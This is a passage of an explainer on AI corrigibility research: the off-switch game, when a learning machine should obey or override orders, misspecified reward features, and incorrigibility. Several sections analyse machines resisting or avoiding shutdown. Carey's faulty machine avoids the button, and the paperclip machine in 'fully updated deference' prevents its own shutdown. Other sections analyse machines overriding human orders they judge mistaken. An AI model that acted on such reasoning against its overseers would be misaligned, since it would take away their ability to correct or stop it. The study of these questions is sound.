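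In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the human first sends the machine a list of choices she has made between pairs of options, and the machine then considers replacing the current arrangement with a new option. They argue that she gains nothing by misreporting her choices, because the machine pursues her payoff. They allow for an exception when random noise distorts her choice in a single round, and leave the proof for repeated rounds to later work.

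In one of their examples, risotto recipes differ only in the amount of butter, on a scale from 1 to 9. The human reports in her message that she prefers 6.5 to 3.5, 7 to 5, 3.5 to 8.5 and so on. The machine's belief is a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves, where each curve gives the worth of every amount of butter. At the start, many smooth curves are possible. Each choice she reports rules out the curves that contradict it or, if she sometimes errs, makes them less probable.

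After thirty choices, the machine's average curve produces the same preferences as her true one but has a different shape. Choices made without error show how she ranks the recipes, but not how much she prefers one to another. Weighing possible benefits against possible harms requires knowing how strong those preferences are, so the machine's decision to wait or act depends partly on the assumptions it started with.

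To model mistakes, Benavoli and colleagues add random noise to the worth of each option at the moment she chooses. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, she picks option z over option y with probability

Φ((worth of z − worth of y) / (√2 s)),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve that gives the probability of a standard normal variable falling below a given value. This curve is very similar to the logistic one. Suppose the machine's belief about how much better the new option is has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. It then waits up to s ≈ 2.35, at which point she misjudges a difference of 1 about 38% of the time. That is the same error rate as at β = 2, where the threshold lay for the logistic curve.

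Benavoli and colleagues prove that the value of waiting falls into four cases:

| | Machine is certain of her utility | Machine is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Human is rational** | Waiting ties with the best alternative | Waiting is always optimal |
| **Human sometimes errs** | Waiting is never optimal | Waiting is optimal if its expected payoff is at least that of the best alternative |

If the human can make mistakes, a machine will wait for her only if it is uncertain about what she wants, but uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will wait. A machine that is certain overrides her just as readily when its estimate is wrong as when it is right.

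They also ran 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a utility curve at random, generated 30 noisy choices from it, and computed the best decision for four versions of the machine. Three versions tracked their uncertainty with different degrees of approximation. Their decisions differed little, which is some evidence that a rough measure of uncertainty works almost as well as an exact one. The fourth kept only the most probable curve, much as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred, as the theorem already implied.

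In a longer paper from the same year, Benavoli and colleagues consider how the machine should choose which option to propose. It could propose the option with the largest expected improvement over the current arrangement. It could instead propose whatever the human is most likely to approve, a strategy they call "corporate" because it leads to many messages, from which companies that charge by use profit. If the human is rational and the machine knows her utility, a machine following this strategy may suggest any improvement, however small. Third, the machine could look for good options that she is also likely to recognise as good, given the mistakes she makes.

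Messages may also carry a penalty. The penalty for her original list doesn't affect the machine's decision, because it applies whatever the machine does next. But letting her decide takes one more message, and the penalty for that message applies only if the machine waits. For a machine that is certain of her utility, this breaks the tie in the table, so it never waits, even for a perfectly rational human. An uncertain machine still waits if Δ exceeds the penalty. Benavoli and colleagues advise a human who values her supervision not to penalise messages. She can follow that advice if she sets the penalty herself, but not if answering takes time that she needs for something else.

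### When neither option is better

Benavoli and colleagues also study a human whose answers are unreliable for a reason other than random noise. She can tell two options apart only if their utility to her differs by more than a fixed limit, and otherwise reports that she can't choose. A machine that is certain of her utility still overrides her when the difference is within the limit, but has no reason to when it is larger, because she then never errs. For such a machine to have no reason to override her, she only has to be reliable in the case at hand.

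An employee may also be unable to choose because two of her aims conflict. Suppose a refund would cost the shop 2 units of cash and gain it 3 units of goodwill, and she has no fixed rate of exchange between the two. She might reasonably say that neither paying nor refusing is better. But people who collect preference data, including data for training language models, usually make respondents pick one.

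The longer paper models how such forced choices look to the machine. It assumes that she weights cash by w and goodwill by 1 − w, and that w varies somewhat between occasions. Paying the refund then scores −2w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 5w, which is positive if w is below 0.6. If w follows a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she pays about 84% of the time and refuses about 16%, in identical cases. If the refund gained the shop 2 units of cash as well as the goodwill, she would pay every time.

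More generally, let d₁ and d₂ be the advantages of one option on the two aims, t the average weight on the first aim, and τ the standard deviation of that weight. She picks that option with a probability of approximately

Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|)).

This has the same form as the formula for random noise, except that the amount of noise varies between pairs of options and tends to be largest where her aims conflict. A machine that assumes she has a single utility function will treat her changes of mind as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate, it will override her, even though she has made no mistake about either cash or goodwill.

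Benavoli and colleagues propose letting the human answer that two options are incomparable, and having the machine learn a separate utility function for each aim. They prove that, with a rational human, waiting is then never *dominated*, meaning that no alternative beats it on every aim. This is weaker than the original result, in which waiting was optimal. An assistant that pays at once might do better on goodwill and worse on cash than one that waits, and the theorem doesn't determine whether it should pay or wait. Benavoli and colleagues expect a machine that has to estimate several utility functions to be more uncertain and therefore to defer more often, but they haven't proved it.

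## Obeying the order or serving the preference behind it

In the off-switch game, the human only approves or stops an action that the machine has chosen. An order gives the machine more information because it picks one action out of many, and a long series of orders can reveal in some detail what a person wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a machine that learns a person's preferences from their orders and is free to ignore the latest one. Software with a similar aim existed by 1970, when "Do What I Mean" packages corrected errors in code by guessing what the programmer had meant to write.

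### The supervision model

Each action has several *features*, which are numbers that describe it, such as how much cash it leaves the shop. The human has a weight for each feature, and θ stands for the full set of weights, which, as in the assistance game, only she knows. Each step of the game runs as follows:

1. Human and machine both see the available actions and their features.
2. The human orders one of the actions.
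3. The machine estimates θ from this order and all earlier ones, then takes whichever action scores best under its estimate.
4. Both receive the same reward, which is the sum of the action's features multiplied by the true weights. A new, unrelated set of actions follows.

Because the steps are unrelated, the machine has no reason to experiment or plan ahead. The human is noisily rational, meaning she orders better actions more often than worse ones, with an error parameter β.

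Suppose the refund assistant can refuse a claim, send a voucher or refund the full price. The employee gives a weight of 1 to each unit of cash kept and 1 to each unit of customer goodwill. With β = 2, her orders look like this:

| Action | Cash kept | Goodwill | Worth to her | Share of her orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4 | 0 | 4 | 27% |
| Voucher | 2 | 3 | 5 | 45% |
| Full refund | 0 | 4 | 4 | 27% |

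*Obedience* is the probability that the machine does what she orders. The *autonomy advantage* is the expected extra reward the machine earns over one that follows every order. An assistant that always obeys earns 0.45 × 5 + 0.55 × 4 = 4.45 on average. One that knew her weights would send a voucher every time and earn 5, for an autonomy advantage of 0.55 and an obedience of 45%.

### Why disobedience pays

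When the machine follows an order, it does exactly as well as an obedient machine would, so it can have a positive autonomy advantage only if it sometimes disobeys.

The best possible machine computes the posterior mean of θ, which is the average of the reward weights under its belief given all the orders so far. It then takes the action that scores highest under those average weights. Since the reward is a weighted sum, this score equals the action's expected reward. The machine can always follow the order, so it never expects to earn less than an obedient one.

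Milli and colleagues prove that the machine obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. An order from a rational human rules out all weights θ under which another action would have been better, so her latest order is the best action under every set of weights that remains possible, and also under their average. If she makes mistakes, the machine eventually learns θ well enough to recognise some mistaken orders, and it gains by not following them.

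Obedience falls as the machine learns. The first order is all the evidence it has, but after a hundred orders, one surprising order barely changes its estimate. As the estimate approaches the true weights, the autonomy advantage rises to its maximum and obedience falls to the probability that the human orders the best action. The refund assistant ends up sending a voucher whatever the employee orders. It still "obeys" 45% of the time, but only because she orders a voucher that often.

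The paper's simulations follow this pattern. They use ten actions, ten features and β = 2, and draw the weights and features from normal distributions. Over 100 steps, obedience falls from 1 towards the probability that an order is the best one, which is a little under one half by a rough calculation.

Milli and colleagues also varied β between 1 and 10. With a noisier human, the autonomy advantage grew more slowly but ended up larger. It ended up larger because an obedient machine earns less when the orders are worse, while a machine that has learned θ earns the same however noisy the orders were.

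### Which estimate to use

Averaging over all possible weights can require a lot of computation in complex settings. The *maximum likelihood* estimate requires less. It is the set of weights that makes the orders so far most probable, regardless of the probabilities the machine assigned to the weights beforehand.

A machine that acts on an estimate of θ can follow an order only if some set of weights makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose three actions have the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weights make the middle action the single best choice, so an order for it is *dominated*, and the machine won't follow it. Milli and colleagues prove that the maximum likelihood machine follows every first order that is not dominated:

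1. If some weights make the ordered action best, multiplying those weights by a large number raises the stakes, and a noisily rational human errs less when more is at stake. With large enough weights, the order has a probability above one half.
2. The maximum likelihood estimate makes the order at least as probable as those weights do, so it also gives the order a probability above one half.
3. The most probable order is always the one for the best action. The ordered action is therefore best under the estimate, and the machine takes it.

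Larger weights always make the order more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum unless the designer caps their size. With this cap, the maximum likelihood machine follows its first order whenever any other machine of this kind would.

A machine that uses the posterior mean may disobey even the first order. Suppose the assistant starts out 95% sure that the employee cares only about cash, and gives the remaining 5% to her true weights. She orders a voucher. With β = 2, someone who cared only about cash would order the voucher by mistake 24% of the time, so the order raises the probability of her true weights to only about 9%, and the assistant refuses the claim. If the assistant assumed β = 0.5 instead, that mistake would happen less than 2% of the time, so the probability of her true weights would rise to about 70%, and the assistant would send the voucher. A maximum likelihood machine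 with the same two possibilities picks her true weights in both cases.

In general, the probability of each order depends only on θ divided by β. If the machine assumes a β twice the true value, its maximum likelihood estimate of every weight also doubles, so it ranks the actions exactly as before, provided the estimate stays below the cap. The posterior mean lacks this robustness because it also depends on the machine's prior belief about how large the weights are likely to be, and β determines how far each order shifts that belief. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that a machine that overrates the human's rationality is too obedient, while one that underrates it is too disobedient.

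Robustness to β also has a drawback, because a maximum likelihood machine would follow the toddler's first order as readily as an adult's. In the off-switch game, the self-driving car should not wait for the toddler because the toddler's β is high. The result also doesn't cover people whose mistakes don't fit the noisily rational model, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't fit it.

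### Missing and surplus features

So far, the machine's model has included the features that matter. Now suppose the assistant tracks cash but not goodwill. It can then compare the three actions only by the cash they leave, which is 4 units for refusing, 2 for the voucher and 0 for a full refund. Refusing is best if the weight on cash is positive, and a full refund is best if it is negative. No weight makes the voucher the single best choice.

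The assistant has correctly learned from other cases, where no goodwill was at stake, that a unit of cash is worth 1. When the employee orders a voucher, the assistant treats the order as one of her ordinary mistakes and refuses the claim. Refusing is worth 4 and obeying her is worth 4.45 on average, so the autonomy advantage is −0.45. Further voucher orders may change the assistant's estimate of what cash is worth to her, but they can't lead it to send a voucher.

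Milli and colleagues simulated this problem by letting a maximum likelihood machine see between 1 and 20 features, when exactly ten mattered to the human. Hadfield-Menell describes how the results changed over time:

| | Some of the ten features missing | Irrelevant features added |
|---|---|---|
| First order | Too disobedient, loses reward | No effect |
| After 10 steps | Too disobedient, loses reward | Too obedient, fails to correct some mistakes |
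| After 100 steps | Still too disobedient | Loss has disappeared |

The machine still had a positive autonomy advantage with surplus features, but the advantage could be negative with too few, meaning that an obedient machine would have done better. A rough calculation for these settings suggests that the machine needs to see about half of the ten features to do better than an obedient one, even after many orders.

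The two errors have opposite effects because every additional feature gives the machine more ways to explain an order. A machine that uses only one feature can rank at most two of the ten actions as best, the one with the highest value and the one with the lowest, so it disobeys most other orders from the start. A machine with surplus features, which Hadfield-Menell calls "ineffective, but aligned", can more easily find weights that fit even a mistaken order, and it needs more orders to learn that those features don't matter.

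Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err towards a more complex model. This helps only with features that a designer suspects might matter.

### A ten-order trial period

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the machine to detect that features are missing. It relies on the fact that a maximum likelihood machine follows any first order that is not dominated:

1. The machine obeys the first ten orders, whatever they are.
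2. It takes each of the ten orders separately, as if it were the first, and computes the maximum likelihood estimate from that order alone.
3. It checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action under that estimate, and works out the share of the ten orders that pass.
4. If the share is not close to 1, the machine probably lacks some features, and it continues to obey every order.
5. Otherwise, it estimates θ from all the orders and starts to act on its own judgement.

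In the simulations, the trial raised the autonomy advantage when features were missing and did not reduce it otherwise. It is less clear how to run such a trial with the posterior mean, which can lead the machine to reject a first order because of its prior belief even when no features are missing.

Every voucher order fails the check for the assistant that tracks only cash. If all ten trial orders concern claims like the one above, the chance of at least one voucher order is 99.8%. If only one claim in twenty is like this and the others raise no problem, the chance is about 20%, so the assistant will usually finish the trial without any sign that something is missing.

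The test also needs enough actions to choose from. Barring coincidences, if the actions outnumber the features by at most one, some set of weights can explain any order. In the simulations, a machine that sees nine of the ten features will therefore always pass, which does little harm because the nine features still give a good estimate of an action's value. But an assistant that can only pay or refuse would pass with cash as its sole feature, however much the employee cares about goodwill. Adding features to the model, as the paper recommends, makes the test less sensitive to those still missing.

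Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, took a different approach with a robot arm that moves cups to a table. Their robot estimates both the error rate β and the weights θ. A high estimated error rate under every set of weights indicates that a feature is missing. Because the robot can infer only the ratio of θ to β from behaviour, they fix the overall size of the weights.

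In one example, a simulated human guides the arm to keep the cup away from her body, but the robot considers only efficiency of movement and the distances to the table and a laptop. It ends up assigning nearly equal probabilities to all sets of weights and treating the highest error rates as the most likely.

Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot in this position could stop and ask for clarification, or in some settings ignore the correction and continue its task. Ignoring the correction is the opposite of what Milli and colleagues recommend, and it repeats the refund assistant's mistake if a feature is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) describes a later method in which the robot starts learning a new feature instead. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot can also mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially if its model is rich enough to explain most of what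 people do.

### Obedience for now

Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err towards obedience for now. This advice is consistent with their theorem that the best machine gains by disobeying a human who makes mistakes. The theorem measures the gain by the machine's own belief, so it holds only if that belief and the machine's model of the human are sound. Even the assistant that tracks only cash expects to gain by refusing the claim.

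The possible losses are unequal too. If the model is complete, the refund assistant loses at most 10 × 0.55 = 5.5 by obeying ten orders unnecessarily. If the model omits goodwill, the assistant loses 0.45 on every such claim where it acts on its own judgement, and the total has no limit. This difference is a good reason to begin with obedience and relax it once there is evidence that the model is adequate. It gives little support for permanent obedience, because the losses from following mistaken orders also keep growing, and even less for obeying rare orders that would cause serious harm.

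The numbers come from simulations in which an idealised learner takes orders from a simulated human. The learner knows that the reward is a weighted sum of features and knows how the human's mistakes arise. The features are independent random numbers. If a missing feature tends to rise and fall with a visible one, as cash and goodwill might, the learner will also learn the wrong weight for the visible one. Milli and colleagues published their code, so others can rerun the simulations with different settings.

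The simulated human also gives orders as if no machine were learning from them. A real employee might choose an order partly to teach the assistant. In a podcast interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell said that people would probably act differently if they knew a robot was watching. He described assistance games as mainly a tool for analysis rather than a method for building systems, and doubted that current methods could track the kinds of uncertainty that advanced systems would need.

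The model leaves out one clear benefit of obedience: people can plan around a machine that reliably follows orders. Because the model's steps are unrelated, predictability adds no value in it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) argues that a machine designed to preserve people's ability to reach their goals would make binding commitments about how it responds to commands, so that they can plan around it. The model also gives the human no way to object when the machine disregards an order. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) proposes a further stage in which she can insist, and the machine then has to reconsider its refusal.

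## When the machine's picture of human values is wrong or finished

The assistant that tracks only cash can't learn to care about goodwill, no matter how many orders it receives. The off-switch game can fail in a similar way through premise 2, which requires the machine to be unsure what the human values and to have a sound belief about it. That belief can be wrong from the start. Even if it isn't, the machine may eventually expect to learn nothing more from people.

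### How uncertain to make the machine

A designer can make a machine defer more by programming it to treat the evidence about a customer's preferences as noisier than it is. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that more uncertainty than the evidence warrants lowers the average payoff.

The refund example shows why. Suppose again that the customer's past orders point to the right decision nine times in ten, and that the designer chooses how far the assistant trusts them. The average payoff per claim then depends on that choice and on how often the employee is right:

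| The assistant treats the records as | Employee right 80% of the time | Employee right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 1.88 (always waits) | 2.57 (always waits) |
| Right nine times in ten | 2.34 (follows the records) | 2.57 (always waits) |
| Infallible | 2.34 (follows the records) | 2.34 (follows the records) |

An assistant that ignores the records loses 0.46 per claim with the first employee, who is less reliable than the records. An assistant that trusts the records completely loses 0.23 per claim with the second employee, who is more reliable than the records. Only an assistant that accurately estimates the records' reliability gets the best available payoff with both employees.

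Extra uncertainty does more harm when there are more options, because the human can judge only the action the machine proposes. Suppose a claim has ten possible remedies, one worth 4 and the rest −6. An assistant with no idea which is right will propose the good one a tenth of the time, so even if an employee stops every bad proposal, the average payoff is only 0.4. With two remedies, it would be 2.

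Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists calibrated uncertainty as a condition for deference, along with human interventions that are rational enough to be informative.

The machine gains by waiting for a human only if its uncertainty also includes the possibility that acting would do harm. Suppose the assistant believes that a refund is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. Paying is better in both cases, so it gains nothing by waiting. If the employee wrongly stops one good refund in a hundred, Δ is −0.04 and the assistant pays without waiting for her.

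Suppose this belief is wrong and 30% of refunds are worth −6, as in the original example. If the employee stops all of these, waiting is worth 0.7 × 0.99 × 4, or about 2.77, and paying at once is worth 1.0. The assistant therefore loses about 1.77 by overriding her to save 0.04.

### An error in the reward function

A programming mistake can produce this kind of belief. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. (CIRL, short for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original name for the assistance game.) θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. The human recommends an action, and the machine decides.

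In 90% of cases, the machine has the correct reward function. In the other 10%, a sign error makes it value the risky action at 2 + 52θ, which is 2 when θ = 0 and 54 when θ = 1. The faulty machine is still unsure about θ and assigns it the right probabilities. But it values the risky action above the safe one for both values of θ, so nothing the human recommends can change its choice.

In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1. The human loses 50 in each of these cases, which lowers her expected payoff by 2.5. She can gain at most 2 in any other case, which adds at most 1.9. Her expected payoff is therefore negative whatever she recommends.

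Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the machine has started on the risky path. This doesn't help, because the faulty machine expects at least 2 from carrying on and assumes that the human errs up to 1% of the time, so it treats her order as a mistake.

The outcome improves if the programmers hard-code the machine to shut down on command, whatever it calculates. The human can then recommend the safe action every time. A correct machine takes it and earns 1. A faulty machine starts on the risky path, but she shuts it down, which earns 0 and makes the average 0.9.

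But a faulty machine that knows about the shutdown command will avoid any situation in which the human can give it, if another route leads to the same reward. Carey tries two repairs. The first is a large reward for shutting down, but this makes even the correct machine shut itself down, so it does no useful work. The second gives the machine, when it shuts down, the reward it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button slightly reduces the machine's reward, but fails if avoiding it slightly increases the reward, for instance because the machine can put the button's hardware to another use.

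The ten-order trial that Milli and colleagues proposed would also miss some errors of this sort. Carey imagines a machine whose model treats two different actions as one. Suppose the refund assistant records both "close the claim and pay" and "close the claim without paying" as "close the claim". During the trial, the employee always orders the first. The assistant finds that it predicted every order correctly, so it passes the test and may then close every claim without paying. If it confuses shutting down with another action, it can ignore shutdown orders forever.

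Carey proposes basing safety on a small module that watches for shutdown commands and is simple enough for people to verify its code rigorously. First, the module must be able to override whatever the machine is doing. Second, the machine must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module, and should have a small incentive to keep it. Both conditions must hold even if the designers made mistakes in the reward function, the prior or the list of actions. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one. The hard-coded machine meets the first condition, and the failed repairs suggest that the second is much harder to meet.

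Any design fails if its programmers make a large enough mistake. Carey also chose the example's 10% error rate and loss of 50, so it shows how deference can fail but not how often it will. Carey answers that people need a shutdown button precisely when the other safeguards have failed. This is a good answer because a button that works only when the reward function is correct protects against very little.

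Errors like this can also appear after the programmers have finished. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes a machine that drops concepts such as consent or harm when it modifies its own model to do better at a narrow task. The machine then treats human corrections that depend on those concepts as noise or isolated exceptions.

### A machine with nothing left to learn

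Reading the customer's records cut the refund assistant's incentive to wait from 1.8 to about 0.27. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* considers the limit of this effect. The article is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-authored the 2015 corrigibility paper with Soares. It argues that a machine that foresees its own learning may resist shutdown before it has learned much.

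Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with a machine that has three equally likely theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine drops the blue paperclip theory and is left with the other two.

Suppose that, by the machine's own measure, the right product is worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so a half-and-half mixture is worth 5. If the machine lets the programmer switch it off, people will pursue what they really want. They are less capable than the machine but know what they are aiming for, so it expects the result to be worth 7. Of these options, the machine prefers to be switched off.

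The machine may also be able to prevent the shutdown, study people to learn which product is right, and then make that product. If it expects to get the answer right 90% of the time, this option is worth 9. The option is better than being switched off if the machine expects to be right more than 70% of the time.

The argument holds even if the machine never becomes certain. The machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, and then acts on the average of the theories that remain, so it behaves like a machine with a fixed goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives one reason why some uncertainty may remain. If every action that is best under the true goal is also best under a rival goal, the machine can't become certain of the true goal by seeing even a near-perfectly rational human take such an action. An employee who cares only about cash and one who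 also cares about honesty would both refuse a false claim, so a refusal can't show which of them the assistant works for.

One proposal discussed on Arbital is to make the machine believe that it can't learn what people value by watching them, but this would remove its reason to hand over control. The machine defers because it expects people to act on their true values once it is off, and if their behaviour reflects those values, the machine can learn from it. Letting programmers change how the machine learns also creates a problem, because a machine that expects its current way of learning to lead to one goal has an incentive to resist a change that would lead to another.

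A machine that had learned everything about human values would still defer to people only if it took their reaching for the switch as a sign that its reasoning was flawed in a way that more reasoning couldn't fix. Arbital compares this to the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a traveller that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. The article suggests the comparison as a direction for research and doesn't develop it into a design.

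### Whether a finished machine needs correcting

If the machine has learned people's values correctly, then staying on is worth 9 to them and shutting it down would be a mistake. Garber and colleagues prove a related result in their version of the off-switch game: if the human knows nothing relevant that the machine doesn't, the two can do as well as possible without the machine ever waiting. The danger is a machine that has finished learning people's values and got them wrong. In the paperclip example, people want none of the three products.

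In a reply that Astral Codex Ten published with Yudkowsky's answers, Russell argues that this could happen only if the designers gave zero probability to what people actually want. A broad prior would include the truth, and evidence would gradually lead the machine towards it. Russell adds that small errors may not matter. If the prior excludes people's true utility function but includes one that differs by 0.1%, people would still get at least 99.9% of the available utility, probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

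He also points out that "do nothing and keep observing" is itself an action, so the machine should announce it and wait for the human's decision unless the action is certain to be harmless. This is a strong reply. In the example, the machine expects people to be better off if it stays on, so it must account for the programmer wanting to switch it off. If it believes she is rational and informed, her reaching for the switch is evidence that staying on is worth less than 7. The machine has a reason to resist only if it thinks she is making a mistake.

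Yudkowsky expects that any rule for learning human values that people now know how to state would leave the machine, once it had finished learning, with an average far from those values. He grants that such a rule is almost certainly much simpler than a full description of the values. A machine with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but if the programmers left out one line of the code, the machine wouldn't let them add it later.

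Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two seem to disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. A broad prior makes this less likely but isn't enough, because the machine also needs a correct model of how people's behaviour reflects their values. Suppose the employee refuses good claims late in the day because she is tired. An assistant that assumes her mistakes are random will conclude that she values late claims less, and watching her for another year will only make it more confident.

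Russell's 0.1% must also measure the value people lose once the machine has optimised the wrong function. Two functions can agree on almost every familiar case and still lead to very different choices. An assistant that ignores goodwill may agree with the employee about nearly all past claims, yet its best policy by its own measure may be to refuse every claim it can.

A broad prior that included both signs would correct Carey's sign error, because the machine would soon learn from the human's recommendations which sign was right. Carey replies that the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, and mistakes in those could bring the problem back.

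### A machine that would rather not ask

In the models discussed so far, the machine always wants free information. Neth argues that real machines might not, because they may violate the conditions of Good's theorem.

One alternative to expected utility is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, which lets an agent give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Suppose the employee is right 65% of the time. Waiting for her has an expected utility of 1.19, more than the 1.0 from paying at once, so the ordinary refund assistant waits. Now suppose the assistant starts from the worst outcome and weights each improvement on it by the square of its probability. Waiting leads to −6 with probability 0.105, to 0 with probability 0.44 and to 4 with probability 0.455, so its value is

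−6 + 0.895² × 6 + 0.455² × 4 ≈ −0.37.

Paying at once comes to −1.1 by the same method, and switching off is worth 0. The assistant switches itself off without asking because it gives so much weight to the chance that the employee will approve a harmful refund. If inaction carried the larger risk, the same rule could make a machine act without asking.

Other theories allow *imprecise* probabilities, for cases where the evidence doesn't support a single number. Suppose the assistant knows only that the employee is right somewhere between 50% and 100% of the time, and judges each option by the lowest expected utility it might have. Waiting could be worth as little as 0.5, while paying is worth 1.0 however reliable she is, so the assistant pays without asking. Designers might have good reasons to build machines like these, since many people are wary of risk and of unknown probabilities.

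If the employee were never wrong, both assistants would wait, because waiting would be at least as good as the alternatives in every case. So deference is at risk under these theories mainly when the human can make mistakes.

A machine might also doubt its own updating. Conditionalisation is NP-hard, so no known method computes it efficiently in every case, and any physical system can malfunction. Neth shows in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent unsure of how it will update can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information. This matters if the machine has to interpret the human's answer and then choose for itself, but not if it simply carries out the answer.

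Neth's other argument keeps all the assumptions of Good's theorem but does not assume that the machine learns the human's actual preferences. Rob might mishear Alice, or she might lie to him or deceive herself. When Rob is 90% sure she will like the hotel, he stops deferring once the probability of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2%, whatever the cause.

At 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking outright, because Rob would book no matter what she said. He still doesn't object to hearing her answer, but giving it no longer gives her any control.

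Neth accepts that it looks reasonable for Rob to ignore an answer that is probably wrong, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human values correctly, and specifying the right prior over those values is presumably just as hard. Once answers can mislead, whether the machine defers depends on that prior. This is true even of Russell's broad prior, because whether the machine waits still depends on how much probability the prior gives to harm.

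Neth argues that even if machines deferred to people in almost every case, a single failure could be irreversible. In an example borrowed from Russell, a machine's plan to stop climate change permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that was confident enough in the plan, and slightly doubtful of people's answers, would carry it out without asking. Neth also sees no good reason to think that such failures would be rare. Proofs that a machine will defer rely on strong assumptions that real machines may not satisfy, and much less can be proved from weaker ones.

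Benavoli and colleagues argue that people gain nothing by misleading such a machine. This addresses the concern about lying, but not the concerns about mishearing and self-deception. They acknowledge that how machines should keep updating their beliefs is an open problem.

A machine usually forms its own beliefs about the world and uses people's choices only to learn their preferences. If the employee refuses a claim because she believes it is false, but the assistant believes it is honest, the assistant may conclude that she dislikes paying honest customers. Even if it learns her preferences correctly, the two can still disagree about what to do because they believe different things about the facts.

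## When the machine knows something the human does not

Premise 4, that the human knows what matters to the choice, often fails in practice. A software assistant may have read every line of the code it proposes to run, while the person who asked for the code has read none of it. Garber and colleagues built their partially observable off-switch game to study such cases. They keep the other simplifying assumptions: the human is rational, asking the human carries no penalty, and there is one machine and one decision.

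The game runs like this:

1. Chance draws a *state*, which includes everything that affects the worth of the action, including the human's own preferences.
2. Human and machine each receive an observation that depends on the state. Either may have *private information*, which the other player doesn't see.
3. The machine moves, and the human responds if it waits, as in the original off-switch game.
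4. Both receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action went ahead.

A *joint plan* specifies what each player does after each possible observation. Garber and colleagues look for the joint plan with the highest expected payoff and assume that both players know the rules and probabilities of the game.

### Deleting files

In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The machine has code for the job that works on only one version. It is equally likely to be legacy code, for version 1.0, or modern code, for version 2.0, and only the machine knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

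| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

Suppose the machine always waits. On version 1.0, the human expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from running the code, so she stops it. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she approves. Averaged over the four equally likely cases, the payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

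Now suppose the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code yields 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0. The human stops modern code on version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and approves it on version 2.0, where it yields 5. The average is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

The machine has nine possible policies, since it can do three things with each type of code. If the human responds to each policy as well as she can, the average payoffs are:

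| | Acts on modern code | Waits on modern code | Switches off on modern code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Acts on legacy code** | 1/2 | 7/4 | 1/2 |
| **Waits on legacy code** | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| **Switches off on legacy code** | 0 | 5/4 | 0 |

So the best joint plan includes overriding a perfectly rational human, and it does so for her benefit.

This happens because she does not know whether the code is modern or legacy. If the machine always waits, she decides correctly whenever the code is modern and incorrectly whenever it is legacy. She stops legacy code on version 1.0, where it would work, and approves it on version 2.0, where it fails. So if she presses the switch when the code is legacy, the machine can infer that she is on version 1.0 and that the code would work.

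The override still leads to a bad outcome on version 2.0, where the machine runs code that fails. The human would have stopped it had she known its type. A designer who forbids overrides can also do better than having the machine always wait. If the machine discards legacy code and waits when the code is modern, the average payoff is 5/4, so the ban lowers the average by 1/2 in this example, rather than by the 3/4 lost when the machine always waits.

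### When one player knows everything the other knows

One player's observation is *redundant* if it adds no information about the state to what the other player's observation provides. If the machine's observation is redundant, there is a best joint plan in which the machine always waits. If the human's observation is redundant, there is a best joint plan in which the machine never waits. The player with the extra information can work out what any joint plan would do and make that choice alone, so leaving the decision to that player loses nothing.

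This works even if neither player knows the full state. The original theorem is the special case in which the human knows the value of the action and the machine knows nothing that she doesn't. The human can also keep the decision when there is much she doesn't know, as long as the machine doesn't know it either.

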